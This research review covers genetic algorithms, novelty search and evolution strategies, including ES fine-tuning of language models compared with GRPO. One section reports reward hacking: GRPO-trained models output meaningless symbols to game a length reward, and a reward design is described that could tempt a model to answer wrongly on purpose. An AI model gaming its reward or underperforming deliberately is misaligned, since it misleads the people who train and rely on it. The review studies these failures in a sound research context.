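A reward is deceptive if following it leads away from the solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which looks like the wrong direction.

Their main experiment put a robot in a maze and rewarded it for finishing close to the goal, measured in a straight line. A robot that ends up in a dead end beside the goal therefore scores higher than one that gets halfway along the correct route. Selection fills the population with robots that go to the dead end, and any mutant that starts along the correct route scores worse and leaves no offspring.

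Novelty search ignores the reward and selects networks for doing something new. In the maze, a robot's novelty is the average distance from where it stops to the nearest stopping places of other robots, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. If fifty robots have already stopped in the dead end, the next one to stop there scores close to zero, while a robot that stops in an empty corridor scores well even if it is further from the goal. Once robots have filled that corridor, only those that go beyond it score well.

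Lehman and Stanley used the NEAT algorithm with selection for closeness to the goal and with selection for novelty. In the harder of two mazes, selection for closeness succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, and picking parents at random succeeded in 4. Selection for novelty succeeded in 39, after testing about 35,000 networks on average. Those networks had only about 33 connections.

Such and colleagues built a version called the Image Hard Maze for a network of over four million weights. The robot no longer has distance sensors, so the network must steer it using an overhead picture of the maze. The team ran the GA with a population of 20,000, once selecting for reward and once for novelty, and compared it with ES, DQN and A2C, a close relative of A3C. Only the GA that selected for novelty reached the goal.

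The reward-seeking GA and DQN failed by ending in the expected dead end. ES did not reach the dead end in eight of ten runs because it could not reliably pass through a narrow corridor. ES needs a network whose variants do well on average, while the GA needs only one child that gets through.

DQN and A2C used only their default exploration methods in the experiment, and Such and colleagues acknowledged that better exploration might have let both algorithms solve the maze too. The novelty method also relied on a human decision to describe a robot's behaviour by its final position. A robot can stop in only a few distinct places in a small maze, so a search that keeps finding new ones will soon reach the goal. Lehman and Stanley argue that many real tasks limit behaviour in a similar way, because a body can physically move in only so many ways. But it is much less clear how to describe behaviour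 so that a search for novelty would lead to something like a proof or a useful conversation.

Novelty can also be combined with reward, and with ES. In the companion paper *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Conti, Madhavan and colleagues used several populations, each with an incentive to behave differently from the others. In one underwater Atari game, the agent trained with plain ES never came up for oxygen, because it scores no points for a short time while surfacing. With the incentive for novelty, the agent learned to surface and scored far more. OpenAI had not reported this problem in its original experiments.

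### Why selection can work with so many weights

For years, theory gave good reason to expect the Deep GA to fail. On simple test functions, the progress per generation from mutation and selection falls in proportion to the number of weights, so evolving a network of four million weights should be hopeless. Whitelam (2026) offers an explanation in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*

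Whitelam analysed a simplified genetic algorithm in which a single parent has M children each generation, and the best child replaces it unless all of them are worse. Each mutation changes the weights at random, and this change has two parts, one along the gradient of the error and one at right angles to it. If the mutation is small, only the part along the gradient has much effect on the error. The best child is therefore the one that moved furthest downhill, while its sideways movement is random. Over many repetitions the sideways movements cancel, and the average path is the one that gradient descent would take with steps of a fixed length.

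With one child per generation, the average downhill movement is 0.4σ, while the best of 1,000 children moves about 3.2σ. Running a thousand times as many tests gives only eight times as much progress, so it is worth doing only if the tests can run at the same time.

In a network of four million weights, the sideways movement is about 2,000σ long, more than 600 times the length of the downhill movement. The damage it does depends on the curvature of the error. A random step does no harm in a direction where the error is flat, but where the error curves steeply upwards, the same step makes the network worse, and the algorithm has to use smaller mutations to make any progress.

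Whitelam estimates the total effect by adding up the curvatures in all directions and dividing by the largest, which gives a number called the effective rank. The algorithm with one child per generation is then slower than gradient descent by about 2π times the effective rank. If all directions are equally curved, the effective rank equals the number of weights, as the old theory assumed. In real networks, a few directions are sharply curved and most are almost flat. Measurements that Whitelam cites suggest that the k-th largest curvature is roughly proportional to 1/k^a, with a between about 0.8 and 1.3. For four million weights, the formula gives:

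| Curvatures | Effective rank | Times slower than gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 4,000,000 | 25 million |
| a = 0.8 | 100 | 630 |
| a = 1 | 16 | 100 |
| a = 1.3 | 4 | 25 |

If a is above 1, adding weights hardly changes the effective rank. This would also explain why so much random noise in the Deep GA's networks didn't ruin them.

Whitelam describes the slowdown formula as a plausible scaling argument, not a rigorous proof. It assumes the error surface curves upwards by a fixed amount in every direction near the search path, a condition real networks often violate. The simulations confirming the formula used artificial surfaces built to meet this condition. The result about following the gradient is more general, and Whitelam checked it on a real network, though it had only 241 weights. This result also requires a smooth error, and Atari scores are not smooth.

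The theory also conflicts with Such and colleagues' suggestion, based on the Atari results, that following the gradient is sometimes worse than sampling nearby networks and keeping the best. If mutations are small and the error is smooth, this sampling amounts to following the gradient more slowly. Any advantage must come from what the theory leaves out, such as mutations large enough to jump over a dip, a population with several families, or a lucky random start.

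### Rugged landscapes

Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, tested the GA and ES on artificial landscapes to see what happens when the surface is not smooth. Each algorithm had only two numbers to optimise, and two tasks alternated every 100 generations. Each task had its own peaks, and both shared one slightly higher peak, which the search was supposed to find and hold. The team then added ripples, which create a regular grid of small hills with valleys between them.

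In two dimensions, the GA handled the ripples better. It could jump across a valley whenever one child landed on higher ground, so it found the shared peak however deep the valleys were. ES needed mutations of the right size, because small ones did not reach past the valley and very large ones blurred the peaks together.

The team next gave both methods 128 numbers and varied the intrinsic dimension, which here is how many of the numbers the ripples affected, since the rest had no effect on the score. With ripples of medium depth, these are the runs out of 24 that ended on the shared peak:

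| Intrinsic dimension | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| GA | 24 | 24 | 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With shallower ripples, the GA worked until dimension 16 and ES succeeded in every run. With deeper ripples, the GA was already failing at dimension 8, and ES failed from dimension 64 upward.

The GA fails because a mutation changes every number at once and loses a little height on each rippled one. With many rippled numbers, the losses add up until even the best child is worse than its parent. A larger population helped little. ES can improve even when no single sample is good, because all its samples lose about the same height and their ranking still indicates the uphill direction.

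Both works from 2026 therefore support the OpenAI team's view that the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. But a genetic algorithm only slows down in Whitelam's smooth landscapes, whereas it can stop improving altogether in a rugged landscape with a high intrinsic dimension.

### Learning one task after another

In their main experiments, Nisioti and colleagues tested continual learning, in which the task changes without warning and the network has to adapt. They compared the GA and ES with PPO, three variants of PPO designed for changing tasks, and a version that trains a population of PPO learners. The tasks included balancing a pole, driving an underpowered car up a hill, reaching a goal in an empty room, running, and solving physics puzzles from images. The networks had between 371 and 1.1 million weights. Some settings used a sequence of tasks, and others alternated between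 two.

The GA learned new tasks best in 10 of the 18 settings, but in all 18 it forgot old tasks more than ES did. The team measured this trade-off by subtracting the score lost through forgetting from the score achieved while learning. On this measure, ES was significantly better than every gradient-based method in eight settings, and no gradient-based method was significantly better than both evolutionary methods in any setting.

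Reversing the controls, so that "left" became "right", was the hardest change for most methods. On the hill-climbing car and a swinging double pendulum, only the GA fully learned both versions of each task. ES stayed with the first version it solved, because after the switch all its perturbed copies scored about equally badly and gave it no direction in which to improve. The GA's population was more varied, so it was more likely to contain a network that already did well on the new task.

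Novelty search increased this advantage. In one test, an agent crosses a 12 × 12 grid and earns a reward only if all twelve moves are correct, which happens by chance once in 4,096 attempts. Each new task changes which action moves the agent to the right. The plain GA found the reward again after 11% of the changes, and a GA that also selected for novelty found it again after 57%.

Nisioti and colleagues attribute the stability of ES to its solutions covering broad regions of weight space. If the regions for two tasks are broad, they are more likely to overlap, and a network in the overlap can do both tasks. To test breadth, they added random noise to the finished networks and measured how much it took to make half of them fail. ES networks tolerated the most noise, typically about four times as much as those trained by PPO.

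These experiments ran for many simulation steps, 154 million for each pole-balancing task, so the results don't contradict the finding that evolution needs more data. The team judged the GA by the average of its population's weights instead of by its best member, and had to add a rule in two of the environments to keep that average useful.

The gradient-based methods were clearly better at running, both with and without task changes. The running robot was also the only case in which mutating the GA's finished networks clearly lowered their scores more than retesting them did. A high intrinsic dimension could explain this, though Nisioti and colleagues have not shown that the task has one. The same problem could have slowed Uber's humanoid, which they did not test.

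## Fine-tuning language models with evolution strategies

The networks that OpenAI and Uber trained in 2017 had at most about four million weights, while even a small language model has around a billion. Researchers who tried evolutionary methods on language models therefore usually adjusted only a small part of them, in one case a final layer of 325 weights. In September 2025, Qiu, Gan and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab used ES to fine-tune every weight of models with up to eight billion weights. Their paper, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), reported better results than reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Other teams have since repeated parts of the work, but they disagree about whether ES outperforms reinforcement learning and how much of its earlier ability a model loses during fine-tuning.

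### Randomising words or weights

Developers usually do this kind of tuning with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer one token at a time, and a program checks it and returns a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a policy gradient method that makes tokens more probable if they led to more reward than expected and less probable if they led to less. A second network predicts the expected reward, and a limit called clipping keeps each update small. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the second network by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how far each reward is from the group's average, in standard deviations. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives every token of a correct answer a weight of 1.73 and every token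 of a wrong answer a weight of −0.58. Many versions of both methods add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones.

Qiu and colleagues explored by randomising the model's weights, whereas PPO and GRPO explore by choosing tokens at random. At each step, the program tests 30 copies of the model, each with small random numbers (standard deviation 0.001) added to its weights. The copies answer the training questions by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so any difference in score comes from the weights. The program then converts the scores to z-scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. For example, three copies that solved 10%, 12% and 17% of the questions would get −1.02, −0.34 and 1.36. The usual ES update then multiplies each copy's random changes by its z-score.

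Storing all 30 copies at once would take a lot of memory, so the program perturbs the model in place, one layer at a time, using noise generated from a stored seed. After testing the perturbed model, it regenerates the same noise and subtracts it. Each process needs only enough memory for the model and one extra layer.

Qiu and colleagues left out most of the refinements that OpenAI had used, including ranked scores and mirrored pairs of perturbations. The pairs were meant to remove the part of the score that all the copies share, but subtracting the average score already does this. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* later tested mirrored pairs on school maths problems and found no benefit. A tiny change in the weights can alter an early word, after which the two answers diverge and their noise no longer cancels.

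The small number of copies was the main surprise. According to the formula that fitted the 2017 experiments, an estimate from 30 perturbations of three billion weights should have a correlation of only about 0.01% with the true gradient. The estimate may still be useful because, as *Neural Thickets* (2026) argues, improved versions of a pretrained model are common among models with slightly different weights.

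### The Countdown results and their revision

In the Countdown task, the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues trained on 200 such problems and tested on 2,000 others. They used the same ES settings for every model.

The first version of their paper compared ES with PPO and with GRPO at two group sizes, after a small search for good settings for each model. A revised version added GRPO from a more widely used software library, along with Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops some of GRPO's rescaling. These are the percentages of test problems solved:

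| Model | Before tuning | Best RL result, first version | Best RL result, revised version | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

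ES leads in every comparison, but better baselines cut its lead on the 3B Qwen model from 28 points to 17, and on the smallest model from 14 points to one. The revised paper also drops an earlier claim that ES needs fewer samples than reinforcement learning.

All the methods used the same number of answers, but GRPO needed more computation for each one. If every copy answers all 200 problems at each of the 500 steps, a run takes three million answers. ES only has to generate each answer, while GRPO also has to run a forward and a backward pass over it. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, GRPO does four units of work for every one that ES does, so ES outperformed GRPO with about a quarter of the computation. Pretraining took far more computation than either. Even at 1,000 tokens per answer, the run would come to three billion tokens, compared with the trillions in a typical pretraining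 corpus.

The revised paper adds three harder kinds of task. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from a few examples, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights improved from 0.2% to 29.5%. A 3B model learned to solve Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid, improving from about 2% to either 66.5% or 69.5% (the paper gives both figures). Qiu and colleagues reported no reinforcement learning runs of their own on either task. For competition mathematics, they compared a 7B model with three public models trained by reinforcement learning and found ES competitive. They chose the ES checkpoints partly by their scores on the test benchmarks, which they describe as standard practice, but this somewhat inflates the scores.

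### Short answers and reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Qiu and colleagues claimed that ES is less prone to it, based mainly on an experiment in which they trained a 7B model to give shorter answers. The reward depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a model asked to name a primary colour could get full marks for "Red" or for any other three characters.

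Models trained using GRPO with little or no KL penalty sometimes exploited the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. ES earned similar rewards without a penalty, and the team saw no reward hacking. ES also kept models closer to the original. Its highest average reward was 0.919 at a KL divergence of 0.81, while the best GRPO setting that avoided hacking scored 0.911 at 1.59.

Their explanation starts from the 2017 finding that ES favours weight settings whose neighbours also score well. A trick that works only at one exact setting would fail in most of the perturbed copies. GRPO also makes a random choice at every token, so it has more chances to find a symbol that happens to raise the reward.

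This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment used only two training questions and eight test questions. The team also reported that GRPO's rewards varied 15.5 times as much between runs as ES's, but that figure compares the GRPO setting in their table that varied most with the ES setting that varied least. For the two settings with the highest rewards, the ratio is about five.

The explanation also does not rule out reward hacks that still work after small changes to the weights. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, which shares three authors with the Qiu paper, used ES to train models to predict whether they could answer a trivia question. According to the paper, rewarding only the accuracy of these predictions invites reward hacking, because a model could answer every question wrongly on purpose and always predict failure. The team had to anticipate this and design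 the reward to prevent it. They gave one point for a correct answer and another for a correct prediction, so that deliberate mistakes never raised the total reward. With this reward, a 3B model's score for self-knowledge rose from 0.29 to 1.02, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate.

Qiu and colleagues went further and suggested that models tuned with ES are less likely to lose their ethical safeguards, but none of their experiments measured this. Their slides for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning still listed a lower tendency toward reward hacking among the advantages of ES.

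### A different ranking at Berkeley

In January 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, ran Qiu's ES code against GRPO on two small models and four tasks, again with 200 training examples each. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* reports the best accuracy that each method reached on validation problems:

| Task | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, ES | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B, ES | Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO |
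|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons. The Berkeley team summarised the gap as three to four percentage points, but it was 22 points for Llama on Countdown.

That exception helps to explain the disagreement. For the same Llama model, Qiu and colleagues got 16.8% with ES, close to Berkeley's 15.2%, but at most 14.9% with GRPO, far below Berkeley's 37.6%. Qiu's GRPO runs therefore probably fell short of what GRPO can do. On the Qwen model, both methods scored higher at Berkeley, perhaps partly because the Berkeley team reported the peak of each run instead of its end.

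Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tuned both methods on a newer model, Qwen3-4B. The learning rate they chose for GRPO was ten times the one in Qiu's added baselines. After 300 steps, ES was ahead on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points; after 100 steps, it was ahead on three. With careful tuning, then, the two methods seem to reach similar accuracy on a single task, and which one is ahead depends on the model, the settings and when training stops.

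### A random walk that also learns

GRPO and ES reach similar scores but change the model's weights by very different amounts. Hoy and colleagues measured how far training on Countdown moved the weights from their original values, treating each of the four billion weights as a coordinate. The distance was 1.00 for GRPO and 87.28 for ES.

Almost all the ES movement is noise. Suppose the scores contained no information, so that the z-scores were random. Each step would still add an average of 30 random changes to the weights. These steps would point in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths would add up, and the expected squared distance after T steps would be

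α² × T × d / N

where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights and N the number of copies. With the values from the experiment (α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion, N = 30) this comes to 7,500, so the distance should be about 86.6. A run that drew its scores from a lottery would have moved about as far as the real one did. After training on all four tasks in a row, 400 steps in total, the formula gives 173.2 and the measured distance was 173.0.

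The useful part of the movement is too small to affect these totals, but it accumulates from step to step, as it did in the 2017 experiments. Hoy and colleagues also tested models on the straight line between the ES and GRPO solutions. Accuracy stayed high along the whole line, although the two methods had moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions. Qiu and colleagues had already noticed that, in most of their Countdown models, the sizes of the weight changes were hard to distinguish from a random walk, which they found counterintuitive.

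### One attempt or many

When a program can check answers, as with computer-checked proofs, a user can let the model try many times and keep an attempt that works. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, then matters as well as pass@1, the accuracy on a single attempt. For example, on a set of two problems, a model that always solves the first and never the second scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@32. A model that solves each problem 30% of the time scores only 30% on pass@1 but almost 100% on pass@32.

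Reinforcement learning tends to raise pass@1 by concentrating on answers that already work, and rarer correct answers can disappear. Two papers from 2026 report that ES does less of this. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* matched the two methods on total arithmetic, with 32 perturbations for ES and eight answers per question for GRPO. It trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth, already tuned for reasoning, on a harder set of maths problems. These are the average scores, on six varied benchmarks for the first three models and four maths benchmarks for the last:

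| Model | Original, pass@1 / pass@32 | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO has the best pass@1 in every row, and ES has the best pass@32. Most of the differences are small, and ES left the 7B model's pass@1 slightly below its original score. On the harder maths set, training with ES and then GRPO, for the same total number of updates, kept most of GRPO's gain in pass@1 (scoring 52.3) and gave the best pass@32 (79.2).

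Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion weights, more than twice the size of Qiu's ARC model. Hayes and several co-authors also worked on the original ES paper. On GSM8K, ES typically caught up with reinforcement learning at two attempts per problem and did better with more. Across three benchmarks, a 7B maths model tuned with ES solved 84 problems that the original model had failed, and failed 24 that it had solved. The same model tuned with reinforcement learning gained 52 and lost 106. On more than a quarter of those 106, it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time.

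Broader coverage helped even without a checker. When the model's final answer was the most common of many answers, ES overtook reinforcement learning as the number of answers grew.

The team ran the reinforcement learning itself for the GSM8K comparisons. For the models trained on competition maths, including the 7B maths model and the 32B model, it compared against public models that other groups had trained with their own recipes, so those comparisons differ in more than the method. Greedy decoding may also contribute to the advantage. Qiu's code scores each copy only on its most probable answer, so making that answer more probable doesn't raise the score, whereas GRPO keeps raising the probability of correct answers until nearly every sample succeeds. If Hayes and colleagues kept this scoring, some of the advantage could come from it rather than from searching in weight space.

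Nearly all the tasks so far end with one written answer. Training an agent that takes hundreds of actions before it receives a reward would be a harder test. OpenAI's 2017 argument about long episodes suggests that ES should do relatively well there. Hayes and colleagues say future work could use ES to optimise the success rate of multi-step agents directly.

### Whether ES erases earlier abilities

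A model that learns a new task can lose old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The Berkeley team tested for this by training the 1.5B Qwen model on Countdown and measuring its accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the plausible continuation of an everyday scene. With ES, Countdown accuracy had almost stopped rising by step 200, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level. The team attributed the forgetting to the size of the weight changes ES made, which by step 500 were about a thousand times larger than GRPO's and affected nearly all the weights.

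The later papers differ in their training data and in what they count as an earlier ability:

| Source | Model and training | Test of earlier abilities | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 200 Countdown problems | HellaSwag | about 10% below its best | stable |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, four tasks in a row, 200 examples each | MMLU (general knowledge) | −3.7 points | +0.8 |
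| Hoy and colleagues | the same | IFEval (following instructions) | +2.2 | −1.3 |
| *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* | Qwen2.5-1.5B, two passes through GSM8K | five other benchmarks, average pass@1 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

Hoy and colleagues also tested whether training on each new task worsened performance on earlier ones. They described ES with 100 steps per task as comparatively stable, but their appendix reports that the ES models' Countdown accuracy, averaged over three runs, fell from 74.5% just after Countdown training to 64.9% after the fourth task. In a single run with a Llama model, it fell from 37.4% to 20.3%, while GRPO's rose slightly.

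Their measurements also show how Qiu and colleagues could find that ES stays close to the original model. After training on Countdown, ES had changed the model's answers to Countdown problems less than GRPO had, with a median KL divergence of 0.20 against 0.38. But ES had changed answers to chemistry questions, which neither method had trained on yet, more than GRPO had, by 0.14 against 0.01. Qiu and colleagues measured divergence only on short questions similar to the training ones. Hayes and colleagues likewise counted gained and lost problems only in mathematics, the subject of the training. ES can therefore protect abilities close to the task while disturbing distant ones.

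*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* attributes Berkeley's result to overfitting, because a model can adapt to the peculiarities of just 200 problems, compared with about 7,500 in GSM8K. The paper's ES models had also moved more than 40 times as far as its GRPO models, yet on average they kept their other abilities, so moving far does not by itself imply forgetting.

But the two experiments seem to differ in how far the weights moved as well as in training data. By the random-walk formula, a typical weight moves by α√(T/N), which is about 0.002 after 500 steps with Qiu's settings. In the GSM8K experiment, 79% of the changed weights in the same 1.5B model had moved by no more than 0.001, which implies a typical movement of about 0.0008. If the Berkeley team used Qiu's learning rate, its model drifted more than twice as far. Hoy and colleagues provide some support for drift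 as the cause. When they pushed a model along the direction that ES had found, its MMLU and IFEval scores fell in much the same way as when they pushed it in random directions, which can't overfit the training data.

Two experiments could separate these explanations. One would repeat the Berkeley run with thousands of Countdown problems and the same number of steps, so that only the risk of overfitting changed. The other would run ES with random scores, which produces the full drift and no learning. If HellaSwag accuracy still fell, noise would be the cause. Using four times as many copies would then halve the drift, at four times the computation. Resetting weights after training might be a remedy that needs less computation. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* found that resetting most of the changed weights, those that had moved least, to their original values left accuracy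 on the trained task broadly stable. Applying the same reset to the Berkeley model would show whether it also reverses the forgetting.

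## Why a few random changes can improve a model with billions of weights

Qiu and colleagues improved models with billions of weights by testing only 30 random changes at each step. By simple arithmetic, this looks almost impossible. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) splits each random change into two parts: one along the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, and one at right angles to it.

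Suppose the score changes steadily along the gradient and doesn't change in directions perpendicular to it. Let u be the distance a copy moves along the gradient, in standard deviations. Its z-score is also u, because nothing else affects its score. ES multiplies the copy's change by its z-score, so the copy contributes u × u along the gradient. This is positive whether the copy moved uphill or downhill, and it averages 1. With a learning rate of α, the update therefore moves the model an average distance of α along the gradient, however many copies there are.

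The sideways parts partly cancel because they point in unrelated directions, but a model with d weights has d − 1 sideways directions, so averaging over N copies still leaves a sideways movement of about α√((d − 1)/N). This makes the ratio of noise to signal √((d − 1)/N), or about 15,000 for 7 billion weights and 30 copies. Reducing the ratio to 1 would take 7 billion copies.

Sideways movement is harmless in this simplified model, but in a real network it could easily do more harm than the tiny useful part of the change does good. Researchers have proposed two explanations for the success of ES. One is that a pretrained model has so many better versions nearby that random changes often produce one. The other is that even when every changed copy is worse than the original, comparing the copies can still reveal how to improve it.

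### Five thousand guesses

In *Neural Thickets*, Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola of MIT measured how often random changes improve a model. They defined solution density as the probability that a random change to all the weights, with standard deviation 0.001, raises the score by at least a chosen margin. If 30 of 500 changed copies gain at least five points, the density at that margin is 6%.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of randomly changed copies that matched or beat the original rose with model size. Between the models with half a billion and 32 billion weights, it went from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. These figures overstate how many copies are better, because about half would match or beat the original even if the changes only nudged the score up or down at random. Stronger evidence is that the share of copies that gained at least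 5% also rose with size. The better copies were mostly specialists, and those that gained most on one task tended to get worse at others.

If good copies are common, random guessing should be enough to find them. Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, scores each on 200 training problems and keeps the best 50. All 50 then answer each new question, and RandOpt uses the most common answer. There is no second round of changes, so all 5,000 copies can be scored at the same time.

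They gave every method about the same training computation. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model and task | Original | GRPO | ES | RandOpt | ES with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 10.0 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 58.6 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| OLMo3-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.8 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
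| OLMo3-7B-Instruct, chemistry | 27.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 10.8 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 86.7 | 87.5 |

RandOpt usually beats GRPO and ES when those methods give a single answer. But RandOpt takes a vote among 50 answers to each question, so it is fairer to compare it with the last column, where ES does the same. Across the six models and seven tasks, ES with voting did better than RandOpt in 26 of the 42 cases and worse in 15, with one tie.

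The GRPO scores also look too low. GRPO left the Llama model slightly worse at Countdown than it was before training, but Qiu and colleagues had raised the same model's score to 51.3% with reinforcement learning.

RandOpt's main advantage is speed. A smaller run with 2,000 guesses took 3.2 minutes on 200 processors. But it raised the OLMo model's score on Countdown to only 70%, about five points above the original model's, while the full search reached 85%.

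### How much comes from voting

The best single copy is much less accurate than a vote among copies. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, point out that for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, RandOpt scored 59.7% on MATH-500 with a vote of 50 copies but 48.5% with the best one. GRPO and ES both reached 54.1% with a single answer. In their own RandOpt test on Countdown, with 1,000 guesses and a model with 3 billion weights, the best copy raised accuracy from 15.5% to only 18.9%, while a vote of the best 20 reached 50.1%.

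The best copy's score is partly luck. In one GSM8K run, the leading copies' scores rose from about 80% to 88% on the 200 problems used for selection, but their accuracy on new problems stayed flat.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested whether the gains require changing the weights. Before a language model picks the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. They left the model unchanged and gave each "copy" its own list of random numbers, one per token, to add to the logits at every step. One copy might slightly favour "so" in every answer, and another "therefore". They then selected copies and combined their answers by voting, as in RandOpt.

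With 5,000 guesses, changing the logits and changing the weights gave statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each method was better in three of the remaining six.

Voting alone explained much of the gain on strong models. Dufour and colleagues got 92.1% accuracy on Countdown by sampling answers from the unchanged OLMo model and taking the most common one, compared with 91.7% for RandOpt in their replication. Gan and Isola had run a similar control that scored only 66.8%, so they probably underestimated how well voting works without any search. Selection still helped on weaker models. With the 1.5B Qwen model, RandOpt reached 37.4% on Countdown, while voting alone reached at most 34.3%.

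Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that none of this rules out better models near the pretrained one, and they tested no model with more than 7 billion weights. Density is measured on single copies, so voting can't affect it. But a copy can count as better for shallow reasons. Gan and Isola examined RandOpt's gains on GSM8K with the 3B model and found that 19.0% of the questions became correct only because the answer was now in the required format, and another 12.3% because the answer itself changed from wrong to right.

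### Improving while every copy is worse

Dailey and colleagues, who work at the same lab as Qiu, trained a 7B Qwen model on Countdown and on 4 × 4 Sudoku. At each step, they tested 30 copies on all 800 training problems. They also tested the unchanged parent model, which ES doesn't require.

Early in training, many copies scored higher than the parent. Later, almost none did, but the parent kept improving. The same thing happened with a 7B OLMo model. The effect is clearest when every copy is tested on the same large set of problems, because on a small set some copies score higher by luck.

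Dailey and colleagues traced this to three mechanisms. The copies are worse because of curvature. The team took snapshots of the model during training and made 300 randomly changed copies of each, at several distances from the original. Around the pretrained model, the average score hardly depended on distance. After 100 steps of training, it fell as the distance grew, and after 500 steps, the Sudoku copies at the normal distance scored several standard deviations below the parent. Training had moved the model onto something like a ridge, where almost any random step lowers the score.

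The copies' relative scores are still informative. In a space of 7 billion dimensions, the lengths of random changes are typically within a thousandth of a percent of each other. Curvature therefore lowers the copies' scores by about the same amount, and the remaining differences depend partly on direction. Suppose the parent solves 70% of the problems and three copies solve 60%, 61% and 65%. Their z-scores are −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. The parent's 70% doesn't enter the calculation, so ES moves towards the third copy just as it would if all three had beaten the parent.

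To check whether such rankings are informative, the team tested the same 300 directions at different distances from the parent. Directions that did relatively well far from the parent also tended to do relatively well close to it, where real improvements exist.

Finally, averaging shrinks the noise. Each copy changes a typical weight by 0.001. The update averages 30 copies and uses a learning rate of 0.0005, so its noise changes a typical weight by 0.0005/√30, or about 0.00009, which is 11 times less. If the curvature is constant, the loss from sideways movement grows with the square of the distance, so the update loses about 120 times less than a copy does. If the average copy scores 12 points below the parent, the update loses about 0.1 point from sideways movement, and the parent improves whenever the useful part of the update gains more than that.

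This also suggests why 30 copies are enough. More copies would reduce the loss further, but once the loss is small, they can't reduce it by much. On Sudoku, the average improvement per step levelled off at around 30 copies.

Smaller changes would have avoided the paradox, since some of the copies would then have beaten the parent. But when the team made the changes four or ten times smaller, training progressed much less. Even a tiny change to the weights can flip individual answers more or less at random, and when the change is small, these flips hide the effect of its direction.

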